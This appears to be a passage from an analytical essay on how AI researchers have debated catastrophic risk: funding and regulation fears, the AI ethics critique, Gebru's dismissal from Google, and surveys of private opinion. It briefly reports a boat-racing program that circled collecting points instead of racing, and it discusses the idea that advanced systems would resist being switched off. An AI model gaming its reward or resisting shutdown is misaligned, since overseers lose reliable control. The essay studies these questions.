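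Etzioni's article quoted fellows who attacked Bostrom personally. One comment, which the bioethics news site BioEdge repeated, called him a "professional scare monger". An anonymous fellow also likened him to Donald Trump. Within weeks, in a public response to Dafoe and Russell dated 2 November 2016, Etzioni wrote that he should not have quoted the Trump comparison. He had apologised to Bostrom by email, and Bostrom had accepted. In the same response, Etzioni welcomed Dafoe and Russell's agreement that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

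### Atkinson's warning about research money

None of these arguments depends on funding. Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, expressed the fear about money most plainly. On 30 June 2015 ITIF held a debate on whether superintelligent computers were a threat to humanity. Atkinson spoke alongside Russell, Nate Soares of MIRI, and two robotics researchers, Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon.

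Atkinson believed that AI would relieve poverty and cure diseases. "We should be tripling AI research," he said, according to InsideSources, and he thought apocalyptic talk was working against that. According to CIO, a magazine for technology managers, he thought that when experts mention a danger, some politicians and journalists seize on the idea of a robot apocalypse, and their fears could lead to limits on government funding. ITIF's *Will Super Intelligent Computers Become an Existential Threat to Humanity?* (2015) summarised him as warning that "doomsday scenarios" could "dry up funds for research" or set off a backlash that halted progress.

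Atkinson openly supported safety research but objected to how the others talked about it. He wanted researchers to present themselves as responsible scientists who were building safety in and were fairly sure it would work. He told the panel that their earlier statements had instead suggested to policymakers and the media "that we could all die". FedScoop's *Is artificial intelligence a threat?* reports that he accused some of them of Luddism, a reference to the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century.

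Soares answered that nobody was asking the field to stop. He said researchers were putting thousands of person-years and billions of dollars a year into making machines more capable, and very little time into making them do what people want. Even a 5 percent chance of wiping out humanity would be "a huge frickin' deal", he said. But he accepted part of Atkinson's complaint, since he found it hard to appear in a news article without two pictures of the Terminator. CIO's *Will A.I. drive the human race off a cliff* (2015) reported that Russell compared the field to a driver heading for a cliff and hoping to run out of petrol first. Veloso shared much of Atkinson's optimism and thought the benefits outweighed the risks, but she wanted extra research money to build protections into future AI.

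Six months later ITIF gave its annual Luddite Award to "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, who had won a public vote among ten candidates with 27 percent. In the announcement by ITIF (2016), Atkinson said that science-fiction doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and the public, which was "likely to erode support for more research, development, and adoption". He named Musk and Hawking, but conceded that neither was really a Luddite and noted that hardly anyone invested as much in AI as Musk did. *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, published on the Association for Computing Machinery's Ubiquity website, called the award "dumb".

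Atkinson's prediction was plausible to anyone who remembered the AI winters, but he gave no example of a programme that had lost money because of a warning. He was also a policy advocate and had no laboratory that needed funding. The senior researchers who contacted Yampolskiy in 2016 had the same fear, so it existed within the field, but they remain anonymous.

Russell later argued that the danger to a field comes mainly from accidents. Nuclear power lost support after the disasters at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. Between 1991 and 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl. If AI followed the same pattern, researchers who wanted to protect their funding would have good reason to point out faults early. The comparison has a weakness, though, because public fear of nuclear power was part of the reason those accidents led to cancelled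 reactors.

### Dietterich and Horvitz in the middle

Dietterich (2015), in *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, disliked the rhetoric but still took the risk seriously. The phrase "intelligence explosion" suggests that researchers are piling up a dangerous substance, which he jokingly named "Smartonium", until it sets off a chain reaction. He called this an inaccurate picture of the risks. He thought the dangerous step would be to let machines build other machines and give them autonomy and resources, which people could decide not to do.

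The article he published with Horvitz that October took a similar position, in a tone Atkinson would have had little reason to object to. They focused mostly on risks familiar to any engineer, such as programming errors, cyberattacks and systems that follow an instruction too literally. They also wanted research on loss of control to continue, and they asked governments and philanthropists to fund work on AI's risks.

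### The withholding of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory, gave sceptics an example of a warning that seemed to come to nothing. It announced GPT-2, a program that could write several paragraphs of passable English, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. These harms were well short of catastrophe, but the warning came from a laboratory known for its concern about advanced AI.

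Many researchers were irritated when OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in February 2019. Anima Anandkumar, a machine-learning researcher at the California Institute of Technology and the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear and of making it impossible for others to reproduce the work. Researchers normally check each other's results, and they couldn't do so without the model. OpenAI released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

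Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher then at Google, attended a dinner that OpenAI held in San Francisco to discuss GPT-2 with people from universities and industry. He went to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable. Six years later, in *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Carlini (2025) wrote that the worries about GPT-2 had been "completely unfounded" and that it had harmed nobody. Holding GPT-2 back can't explain the lack of harm, because no disaster followed its release either.

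But Carlini later wrote that he had been "right for the wrong reasons", which he considered worse than being wrong for the right ones. GPT-2 was harmless only because it was incompetent. The people who said that later language models could do harm had been right to worry, and he had not taken their argument seriously. By then he was worried about automated fraud, mass surveillance and lost jobs, and he was about to join Anthropic, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff who were concerned about safety.

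Carlini still thought that talk of doom did harm. Because it sounds like science fiction, he wrote, many reasonable researchers also dismissed real dangers that were nearer. He wanted people to talk to the public about risks it was willing to hear about, though he did not ask them to stop worrying about extinction.

### From research money to regulation

After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it became hard to argue that alarm would leave AI short of money. Hinton and Bengio were themselves now warning about AI, and governments were considering new laws. Critics of the warnings began to worry that frightened politicians would regulate the field badly.

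LeCun had not changed his mind about the danger. In June 2023 he called the idea of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, 2023). That October he told the Financial Times that current models were less intelligent than a cat (Business Insider, *You're wrongly conditioned by sci-fi to believe robots want to kill humans*, 2023). Ng disagreed with the new alarm more gently. His newsletter's article *Bengio, Too, Anxious About AI Risks* described Bengio's proposals, including a government register of AI developers, without mocking them, and wished him "great fulfillment in the next phase of his stellar career".

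Ng and LeCun were harsher about the companies. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most powerful models. A large company can afford the lawyers and safety tests that a licence requires, but a start-up may not be able to. Open-source developers also can't promise a regulator how people will use their models, because anyone can download and alter them. In an interview with the Australian Financial Review that October, Ng said that some large technology companies did not want to compete with open-source AI and were stirring up fear of extinction to get laws that would hold it back. In a post on X, LeCun accused Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of attempting regulatory capture. He told Max Tegmark, the president of FLI, that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to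 lobbyists who wanted to ban open research.

Hinton replied to Ng on X that his departure from Google did not fit this conspiracy theory, because he had left so that he could speak freely about the existential threat. Ng answered that he had not alleged a conspiracy and that he knew Hinton was sincere. He still thought exaggerated fear was doing harm by encouraging bad regulation and putting students off a career in AI.

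Hinton's departure is good evidence about his motives, but it doesn't refute the charge against the companies, since a firm can exploit a fear that others sincerely hold. The critics had interests too, as Yampolskiy had said of sceptics in general. Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist, had built its AI strategy around releasing models openly, and Ng invested in AI start-ups.

In May 2026 LeCun made a claim similar to Ng's, saying that a small proportion of high-school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*, noted that no research had measured how warnings about jobs affect such students. A Gallup poll found that 31 percent of people aged 14 to 29 were anxious or angry about AI, up from 22 percent a year earlier, but those feelings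 could come from using AI or looking for work as easily as from reading about extinction.

### The fight over SB 1047

In 2024 the two camps fought over SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener that covered AI models costing more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers of these models to write and follow a safety plan and to be able to shut the models down. The state's attorney general could have sued companies that broke the rules. The bill was meant to prevent harms such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage.

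Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig published a letter supporting the bill in August. They called it the bare minimum for effective regulation, and said that AI systems that could cause a catastrophe faced fewer rules than sandwich shops.

Faculty and students from the University of California and elsewhere signed an open letter against the bill because they expected it to discourage companies from releasing the open models that academics need for research. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made a similar case in Fortune. Universities can rarely afford to train large models themselves, so the older fear that alarm would reduce the field's grants became a fear that it would reduce access to models. Ng argued that the law should regulate uses of models and not the models themselves. An electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, he said,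 and its maker can't guarantee that every buyer will use it safely. Supporters replied that the bill required only reasonable precautions, and only from companies rich enough to spend $100 million on one model.

The companies' positions on California's SB 1047 fit poorly with the charge of regulatory capture. If they had spread fear of extinction to obtain such laws, they should have welcomed the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Anthropic gave it only cautious support after Senator Scott Wiener weakened it. A defender of the charge could answer that OpenAI wanted federal rules, over which it might have had more influence. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying it singled out the largest models and might miss dangerous smaller ones, so nobody found out whether it would have hurt open research.

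## The case that other critics paid more

Ng and LeCun thought that talk of extinction was bad for AI, while many people in AI ethics thought it helped AI companies and the researchers who gave the warnings. In their view, warnings of extinction brought attention, donations and access to governments, while researchers who criticised what AI was already doing lost their jobs.

### Crawford's complaint in 2016

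Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, gave an early version of this view in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, which the New York Times published in June 2016. She wrote that warnings from Musk, Bostrom and others had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences". She called the warnings a distraction from software that was already building racism and sexism into workplaces and courts. She also observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men. A machine predator might be the biggest threat to them, she wrote, but for people who already faced bias "the threats are here".

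That October she and the law professor Ryan Calo made the case to scientists in Nature. *There is a blind spot in AI research* (Crawford and Calo, 2016) describes a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It recommended sending people with asthma home, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The program had learned from records of patients who needed further care, and people with asthma rarely appeared in them because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care. Crawford and Calo wanted researchers to study how such systems affect people over time, and asked governments, foundations and companies to pay for much more of this work. They gave no figures for what either kind of research received, so they did not show that one had taken money from the other.

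People who studied discrimination by machines also met some scorn. Moritz Hardt, who co-founded a workshop on fairness in machine learning in 2014, recalled in Wired that colleagues "thought it was silly to work on this" because they assumed that humans were biased and algorithms weren't (Simonite, 2021, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*). But Google and Microsoft soon took an interest. They sponsored the workshop in 2016 and hired some of the best-known people in the field.

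### Why a distant risk is cheap to endorse

The argument AI ethics researchers later developed starts with products already on sale, such as a face-recognition system that leads police to arrest the wrong person. Fixing such a product costs the seller money, and the seller may have to withdraw it. But nobody is selling a machine that could escape human control, so a company can call that danger a global priority without changing anything it sells. The warning may even help sales by making the company's technology seem powerful. It also leaves legislators and journalists less time for problems like wrongful arrests.

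Alex Hanna, a sociologist, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made much of this argument in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, an opinion piece in Scientific American. They pointed to the voluntary promises that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023, which they called "toothless" and thought were aimed at theoretical apocalypses. According to Horgan's summary in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, their 2025 book *The AI Con* added that stories of doom imply people must entrust their fate to the companies building AI.

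The argument's last claim is that critics of present harms threaten revenue, which gives companies a reason to get rid of them. In 2017 and 2018, Meredith Whittaker helped organise Google employees against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. "You don't mess with the money like that and not get pushed out," she said in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*. She left in 2019 after, by her account, managers told her she could stay only if she would "abandon" her work on AI ethics (AI Now Institute, *Google walkout organizer leaves company after claims of retaliation*). Google says she chose to leave.

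### Gebru's departure from Google

People in AI ethics most often cite the case of Timnit Gebru. In 2018 she and Joy Buolamwini showed that commercial programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph were nearly perfect on white men and highly inaccurate on Black women. Gebru was working at Microsoft, which sold one of the programs. Microsoft issued a contrite statement, and its research lab promoted a newspaper story about the study on its home page. A company could evidently tolerate an employee's criticism of its product, at least when the fault was fixable.

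Gebru moved to Google that September to co-lead its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell. In 2020 she, Bender and others wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a survey of known problems with large language models, which are programs that learn to write by processing enormous quantities of text. These problems included the energy the models use, the prejudices they pick up, and the risk of training them on more text than anyone can document. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, had encouraged her to think about the models' drawbacks. By then, Google was using a language model in its search engine.

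Simonite gives the fullest account of what followed. In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru on a video call to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of several colleagues. Gebru had a week to comply. Her manager had orders to read her a document listing the paper's faults but not to send it to her. According to Gebru's notes, the faults listed included treating its subjects "casually" and being too bleak. She wrote a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper, and the following Monday Kacholia asked her to confirm that she was complying.

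On Tuesday Gebru sent two emails. In one, she told Kacholia she would take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more open process for the future. Otherwise she would leave, once she had given her team time to prepare. The other email went to a list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory. In it she told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because they made no difference, and accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices".

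Kacholia rejected the deal on Wednesday night. She wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects", and that parts of the message to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Gebru said that Google had fired her, while Google maintained that she had resigned.

Dean gave the company's side in an email to staff, which Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints in full alongside Gebru's message to the list. He said the team had shared the paper for review only a day before the conference deadline, though Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for comments. According to Dean, reviewers then found it below Google's standard because it discussed the environmental impact of large models without mentioning research that had made them much more efficient, and bias without mentioning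 recent work on reducing it. He wrote that Gebru had set conditions for staying and that Google respected "her decision to resign".

Gebru described a different process in her message. She said she had told the public-relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and that in two months they had only asked for updates. More than 30 researchers had received it for comment, she said. She asked whether anyone had ever heard of getting feedback on a paper through a confidential document to human resources.

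Gebru has a stronger case than Google about whether she resigned, because she had offered to leave at a later date and Google made her leave immediately. Staff and outside supporters made the same argument in an open letter, which had almost 1,800 signatures when ITPro published *Fired female Google AI scientist claims she was 'constantly dehumanized'*. Dean later apologised for how he had handled her exit, according to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried, and Google promised to grade executives on diversity goals. By then it had also suspended Mitchell, who had used a script to search her work email for notes on alleged discrimination. It fired her in February 2021, saying that she had removed confidential documents.

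Google's reasons for wanting Gebru gone are harder to establish. Kahn (2020), in *Google ethics researcher's departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*, reported that Gebru first blamed her email about diversity. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, other critics pointed out that the paper had criticised the algorithms behind Google's main business. A Google employee told Simonite that resistance to research grew the closer it came to "search and ads" (reprinted in HOLO). Yet many AI researchers who read the paper found it unremarkable, and the two disputes came to a head on the same day. Outsiders can't tell whether Google would have dismissed her over the paper alone. Either way, she lost her job after putting criticism in writing, which is a clearer social cost than anything Krueger describes.

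### The comparison with Hinton

When Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, the Daily Dot reported that many people in technology contrasted his reception with Gebru's. Whittaker called his interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour". She told Fast Company that he had not supported Gebru and Mitchell when they took real risks at a much earlier stage in their careers. Hinton had recently said on CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker replied that the harms were existential for the people suffering them.

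The press did cover Hinton and Gebru differently, but their cases differ in more than the subject of their warnings. Hinton was 75, had won the Turing Award, and gave his interviews after resigning. Gebru was mid-career and criticised her employer's technology while she still worked there. Hinton also told CNN that it is easier to voice concerns after leaving a company, which suggests that he didn't expect to speak with total freedom at Google either.

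It would be fairer to compare Gebru with an employee who said that their own company's next model might cause a catastrophe. That employee would threaten a product as directly as Gebru did, and by Whittaker's reasoning the company would want to get rid of them too. The argument is therefore stronger as a claim about who threatens revenue than as a claim about extinction and discrimination.

### Marketing and distraction

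The one-sentence statement on extinction that researchers and company heads signed in May 2023 drew the same complaint within hours. "Don't be fooled: it's self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm," said Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru had founded after leaving Google. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared the signatories to people shouting "hold me back!" in a fight they don't mean to start. But he told Popular Science that most of them meant well (*Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same hype*).

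A Nature editorial that June made the same point, telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI posed risks today. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven said that vague talk of extinction served as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Bender was still making the charge in May 2026. According to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she told the BBC that the companies were saying "look over here" to draw attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers.

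Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had organised the statement, answered that attending only to present harms would be as reckless as ignoring them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to the Nature editorial, asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. That is reasonable in principle, but it doesn't address Baker's suspicion that the companies would attend to only one.

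A better reply is that the worry is older than the products. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people. A community devoted to the problem had existed since the early 2000s, long before anyone could buy a chatbot subscription. Krueger was worried in 2013, when he was a master's student with no product to sell. The companies therefore can't have invented the idea as advertising, though they could still have found it useful later.

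Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a version of the critique that this reply doesn't answer. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 paper that DAIR presents on its website, they argue that a set of beliefs about a technological utopia led people to want to build human-level AI. If so, it is no surprise that the worry came before the companies, since the same circles produced both. Gebru and Torres also link these beliefs to eugenics. That history might be a reason to distrust some of the people involved, but it doesn't affect whether engineers can control a very capable machine.

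The companies' opposition to SB 1047 supports the critics' argument. Signing the statement had not harmed the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but a year later OpenAI and Google opposed the bill, which would have imposed binding duties to prevent catastrophes.

### How donors helped build AI safety

The claim about donations and access has firmer support. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (First Monday, 2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton studied how people worried about existential risk had organised themselves. They examined web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions, and described an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge.

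Ahmed and colleagues begin with a hypothetical student. She joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence*, decides on a career reducing the risks of AI, and takes a job at a company that builds language models. In her spare time she reads safety papers on the AI safety community's forums. Eventually she realises that the people who guided her choices are also shaping what companies, universities and governments think about AI. Ahmed and colleagues found members of the community throughout those institutions, and found that policymakers on both sides of the Atlantic were turning to them for solutions. They also describe a large amount of funding in 2022 from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, whose fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt that year.

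*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) concludes from the study by Ahmed and colleagues that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation, and that a fairly small group has had an outsized influence on policy. This matches much of Crawford and Whittaker's complaint. But grants from a donor who believes in a cause are different from a company's advertising, and evidence of the grants doesn't establish the advertising. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine AI ethics in depth, so their work can't show which community received more, or whether either gained at the other's expense.

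### Whether extinction crowded out other concerns

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the distraction charge on the public in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. They report the results in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite the real headlines in a single newspaper style so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

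Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table gives the average change among people who read about existential risk, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
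| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the last three rows should show consistent falls. Only one figure is negative, the drop of 0.42 in how much people in Study 2 thought immediate harms would matter. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests some striking results will occur by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger Study 3. The rises in the first row and the rise of 0.18 in the second remained significant after the correction. Across the groups in Study 3, people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and thought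 the immediate harms more likely.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) reached a compatible result from the campaigners' side in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages dealt with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They concluded that warnings of extinction had not produced lasting public mobilisation.

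These results are strong evidence against the idea that worrying about extinction stops a person from worrying about discrimination. They are weaker evidence about institutions. Hoes and Gilardi measured responses to a handful of headlines. A person can take on a new worry without giving up an old one, but a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction and cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues arguing that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Crawford's original complaint was about money and conferences, so a survey of the public can't settle it.

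### Donors and colleagues

This does not necessarily contradict Krueger's story, because the donors were not his colleagues. When Musk made his gift in early 2015, the subject was attracting a lot of money from outside the field, while a student who took it seriously felt like an oddity in his own laboratory.

Donors' money can also make colleagues more suspicious. AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers about the future, has received money from Open Philanthropy and other supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. When it published a large survey in January 2024, some researchers suggested that these links had influenced its questions about extinction. Katja Grace, its lead researcher, told Scientific American that such criticism was hard to prevent. "I guess I could probably denounce EA or something," she said, and pointed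 out that she had written at length about the arguments against AI causing extinction.

Researchers in AI ethics also had a mixed experience. Google helped pay for their conferences and later dismissed two of their leaders, Gebru and Mitchell. Both lost more than Krueger, who kept his place in the laboratory and later became a professor. But their dismissals don't show that his labmates treated him kindly.

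## Whether researchers kept quiet from fear or from disbelief

For most of the decade, few machine-learning researchers said anything in public about catastrophic risk. Krueger thinks many of them were afraid for their careers. But researchers could also have kept quiet because they thought the danger was imaginary or centuries away, or because they had never thought much about it. Some may have avoided thinking about it because they might have had to conclude that their own work was harmful.

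Anonymous surveys can help separate these explanations. People who kept quiet from fear should sound much more worried in private than in public, while people who didn't believe in the danger should sound unworried in both. People who have never considered the question will probably give answers that shift with its wording. Reluctance to think badly of one's own work is the hardest to detect, because people usually avoid an unwelcome conclusion by finding a reason to think it false, which they then sincerely believe.

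### Bengio on looking the other way

Bengio's 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* describes that reluctance most fully. He had read and evaluated Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019. He writes that he understood the argument intellectually but had not absorbed what it meant for him and his career. He kept feeling good about his research, "somehow looking the other way" when it came to misuse and catastrophe. He thinks most people want to see themselves as good and their work as useful, so they dismiss the thought that they may be helping to build something very destructive, or look for reassuring arguments.

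Bengio also lists the arguments that reassured him at the time, which are ordinary reasons for doubt. Human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away. The systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that it was hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to gain a great deal from AI long before it became dangerous, and assumed that a dangerous system would work so differently from current ones that nobody could yet design safeguards for it. He was glad that some people studied AI safety but was content to continue his own research.

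After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bengio first looked for its failures, and he found some. Within a month or two he was impressed, and in the spring of 2023 he cut his estimate for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 percent confidence.

This sequence suggests that disbelief explains much of Bengio's silence. ChatGPT made the danger seem closer, but it didn't make it easier for him to admit that he had contributed to it and, if anything, made the admission more painful. A wish to think well of himself could still explain why Russell's argument alone had not moved him four years earlier. He may also be judging his former self too harshly, since a reasonable doubt can look like evasion to someone who has since changed his mind.

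He doesn't say that he was afraid of his colleagues, though he mentions how hard it is to admit a mistake "in the eyes of others". As the head of a large institute, he had less to fear than a student. He offers his psychological account only as a possible explanation of other people's views, and warns that alarmed people, himself included, have biases too.

### Gates's interviews

Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, asked researchers why they weren't worried. In February and March 2022, Gates interviewed 86 people with papers recently accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine-learning conferences. The invitation did not mention risk. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered three claims: that machines with the general abilities of, say, a chief executive will eventually exist, that very intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended,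 and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being switched off.

Many researchers rejected the first claim. Some thought progress was too slow, or that the field would need entirely new methods. Others said that a machine would need a body, that human creativity was special, or that nobody could build such a thing before understanding the brain. More researchers accepted the second claim, partly because they had seen small versions of the problem in their own systems. In one well-known case, a program that was supposed to win a boat race instead went round in circles collecting bonuses, because that scored more points.

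The third claim met more resistance. Some people said that designers would not build systems that way, or that humans could always physically stop a machine. Others told Gates that it was too early to predict how future systems would fail. Gates partly sympathized, saying that people who worried about AI in the 1950s could hardly have made much progress without knowing about deep learning.

Most of the researchers had not thought about what AI would be like in 50 years. About 76 percent had heard of AI safety, but only about 39 percent had heard of "AI alignment", the usual name for the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. When Gates asked whether they would work on the long-term problem, some said yes, but most were not very interested in changing fields. One person had tried it and found it depressing to work without a community that cared.

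These interviews are good evidence that many researchers in early 2022 did not believe in the risk or had not thought about it, because they gave specific reasons to a stranger who had no power over their careers. However, Gates believed the danger was real and often argued back, which may have made some people more agreeable or more stubborn than they otherwise would have been. Most interviewees were male, and most were senior graduate students in the United States or Europe. Gates also asked what their colleagues thought about AI. The answers might have revealed mistaken guesses about colleagues' views, but Gates left them out of the talk that presents these early results.

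### The AI Impacts surveys

The largest body of evidence on private opinion comes from AI Impacts, which surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. It received 352 replies in 2016, 738 in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports response rates of 17 percent in 2022 and 15 percent in 2023.

In all three years, AI Impacts asked people to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then gave probabilities for five long-run outcomes for humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median probability for the worst outcome was 5 percent each time, so at least half of the respondents gave it 5 percent or more.

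The 2016 result matters most here because the survey took place around the year when, by Krueger's account, people mostly stopped mocking him. A typical author at the two leading conferences gave a 1-in-20 chance of an outcome like extinction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly everybody privately dismissed the danger.

But a researcher could honestly answer 5 percent in the survey, think most public alarm came from ignorance, and not feel that they were keeping anything to themselves. In 2023, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. AI Impacts also asked how far people's concerns about future risks came from misunderstanding AI research, and 55 percent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Only about a tenth had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than people.

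Respondents also read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced machine would deliver exactly what people ask for and not what they want. In 2023, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on at present than other problems in AI. The share who wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023, so most of the rise came before ChatGPT was released.

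### How wording moves the answers

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Respondents | Median answer | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
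| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The second figure should be lower than the first, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. Respondents may have found the more specific story easier to imagine, and so more believable. Chance could also explain part of the gap of four percentage points.

The medians make this difference look much bigger than it is. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10. The median is 5 when 47 percent of them say 10 or more, and 10 when 51 percent do, so it doubles when only about four people in a hundred answer differently.

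Other surveys produced lower figures. In 2019 another team asked machine-learning researchers much the same question about long-run outcomes, and the 524 who replied gave a median of 2 percent for the extremely bad outcome. Wording has a far larger effect on the general public. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Estimates from those who first saw the odds of various rare events differed from the others' by a factor of nearly a million. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but we still can't infer much from the difference between 2 percent and 5 percent.

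Dietterich, one of the computer scientists whom GiveWell had interviewed in 2014, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American that many were asked from the perspective of an "AI-doomer", and objected that some required people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. If a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5 percent chance of disaster if they do, their estimate of the danger is 1 percent, but the survey records 5 percent. This objection applies to the question about long-run outcomes but not to the three questions in the table, which had no such assumption and gave similar results.

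Critics also suspected that worried people were more likely to take part in the survey. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, replied that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that about 95 percent of those who answered any question finished, and that researchers who had thought little or very little about the social effects of such machines gave the same median of 5 percent. This is a good answer to the charge that campaigners had inflated the result, but the last point also makes the result harder to interpret. If people who have thought little about the subject give the same figure for extinction as everyone else, some of them may be using 5 percent to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

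### Two later surveys

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and 111 replied. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) About 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". Yet 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, and 42 percent agreed that AI that outperforms humans is too far away to be worth worrying about.

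Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both of the first two statements. A person can consistently believe that researchers should take a risk seriously and that the loudest people exaggerate it. But a journalist could accurately cite one of these figures as evidence that experts are alarmed and the other as evidence that they are not.

The respondents who were least concerned also knew least about AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63 percent had never heard of instrumental convergence, the idea behind Russell's coffee robot, or knew only the name. Field concludes that explaining the basic concepts better would help. It may, but people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it, so their disbelief could have come before their lack of knowledge. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a fellowship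 with which Field was affiliated, which could have skewed the results toward concern, but safety researchers made up only about 9 percent of respondents. Even if all of them thought researchers should be concerned, about three-quarters of the other respondents did too.

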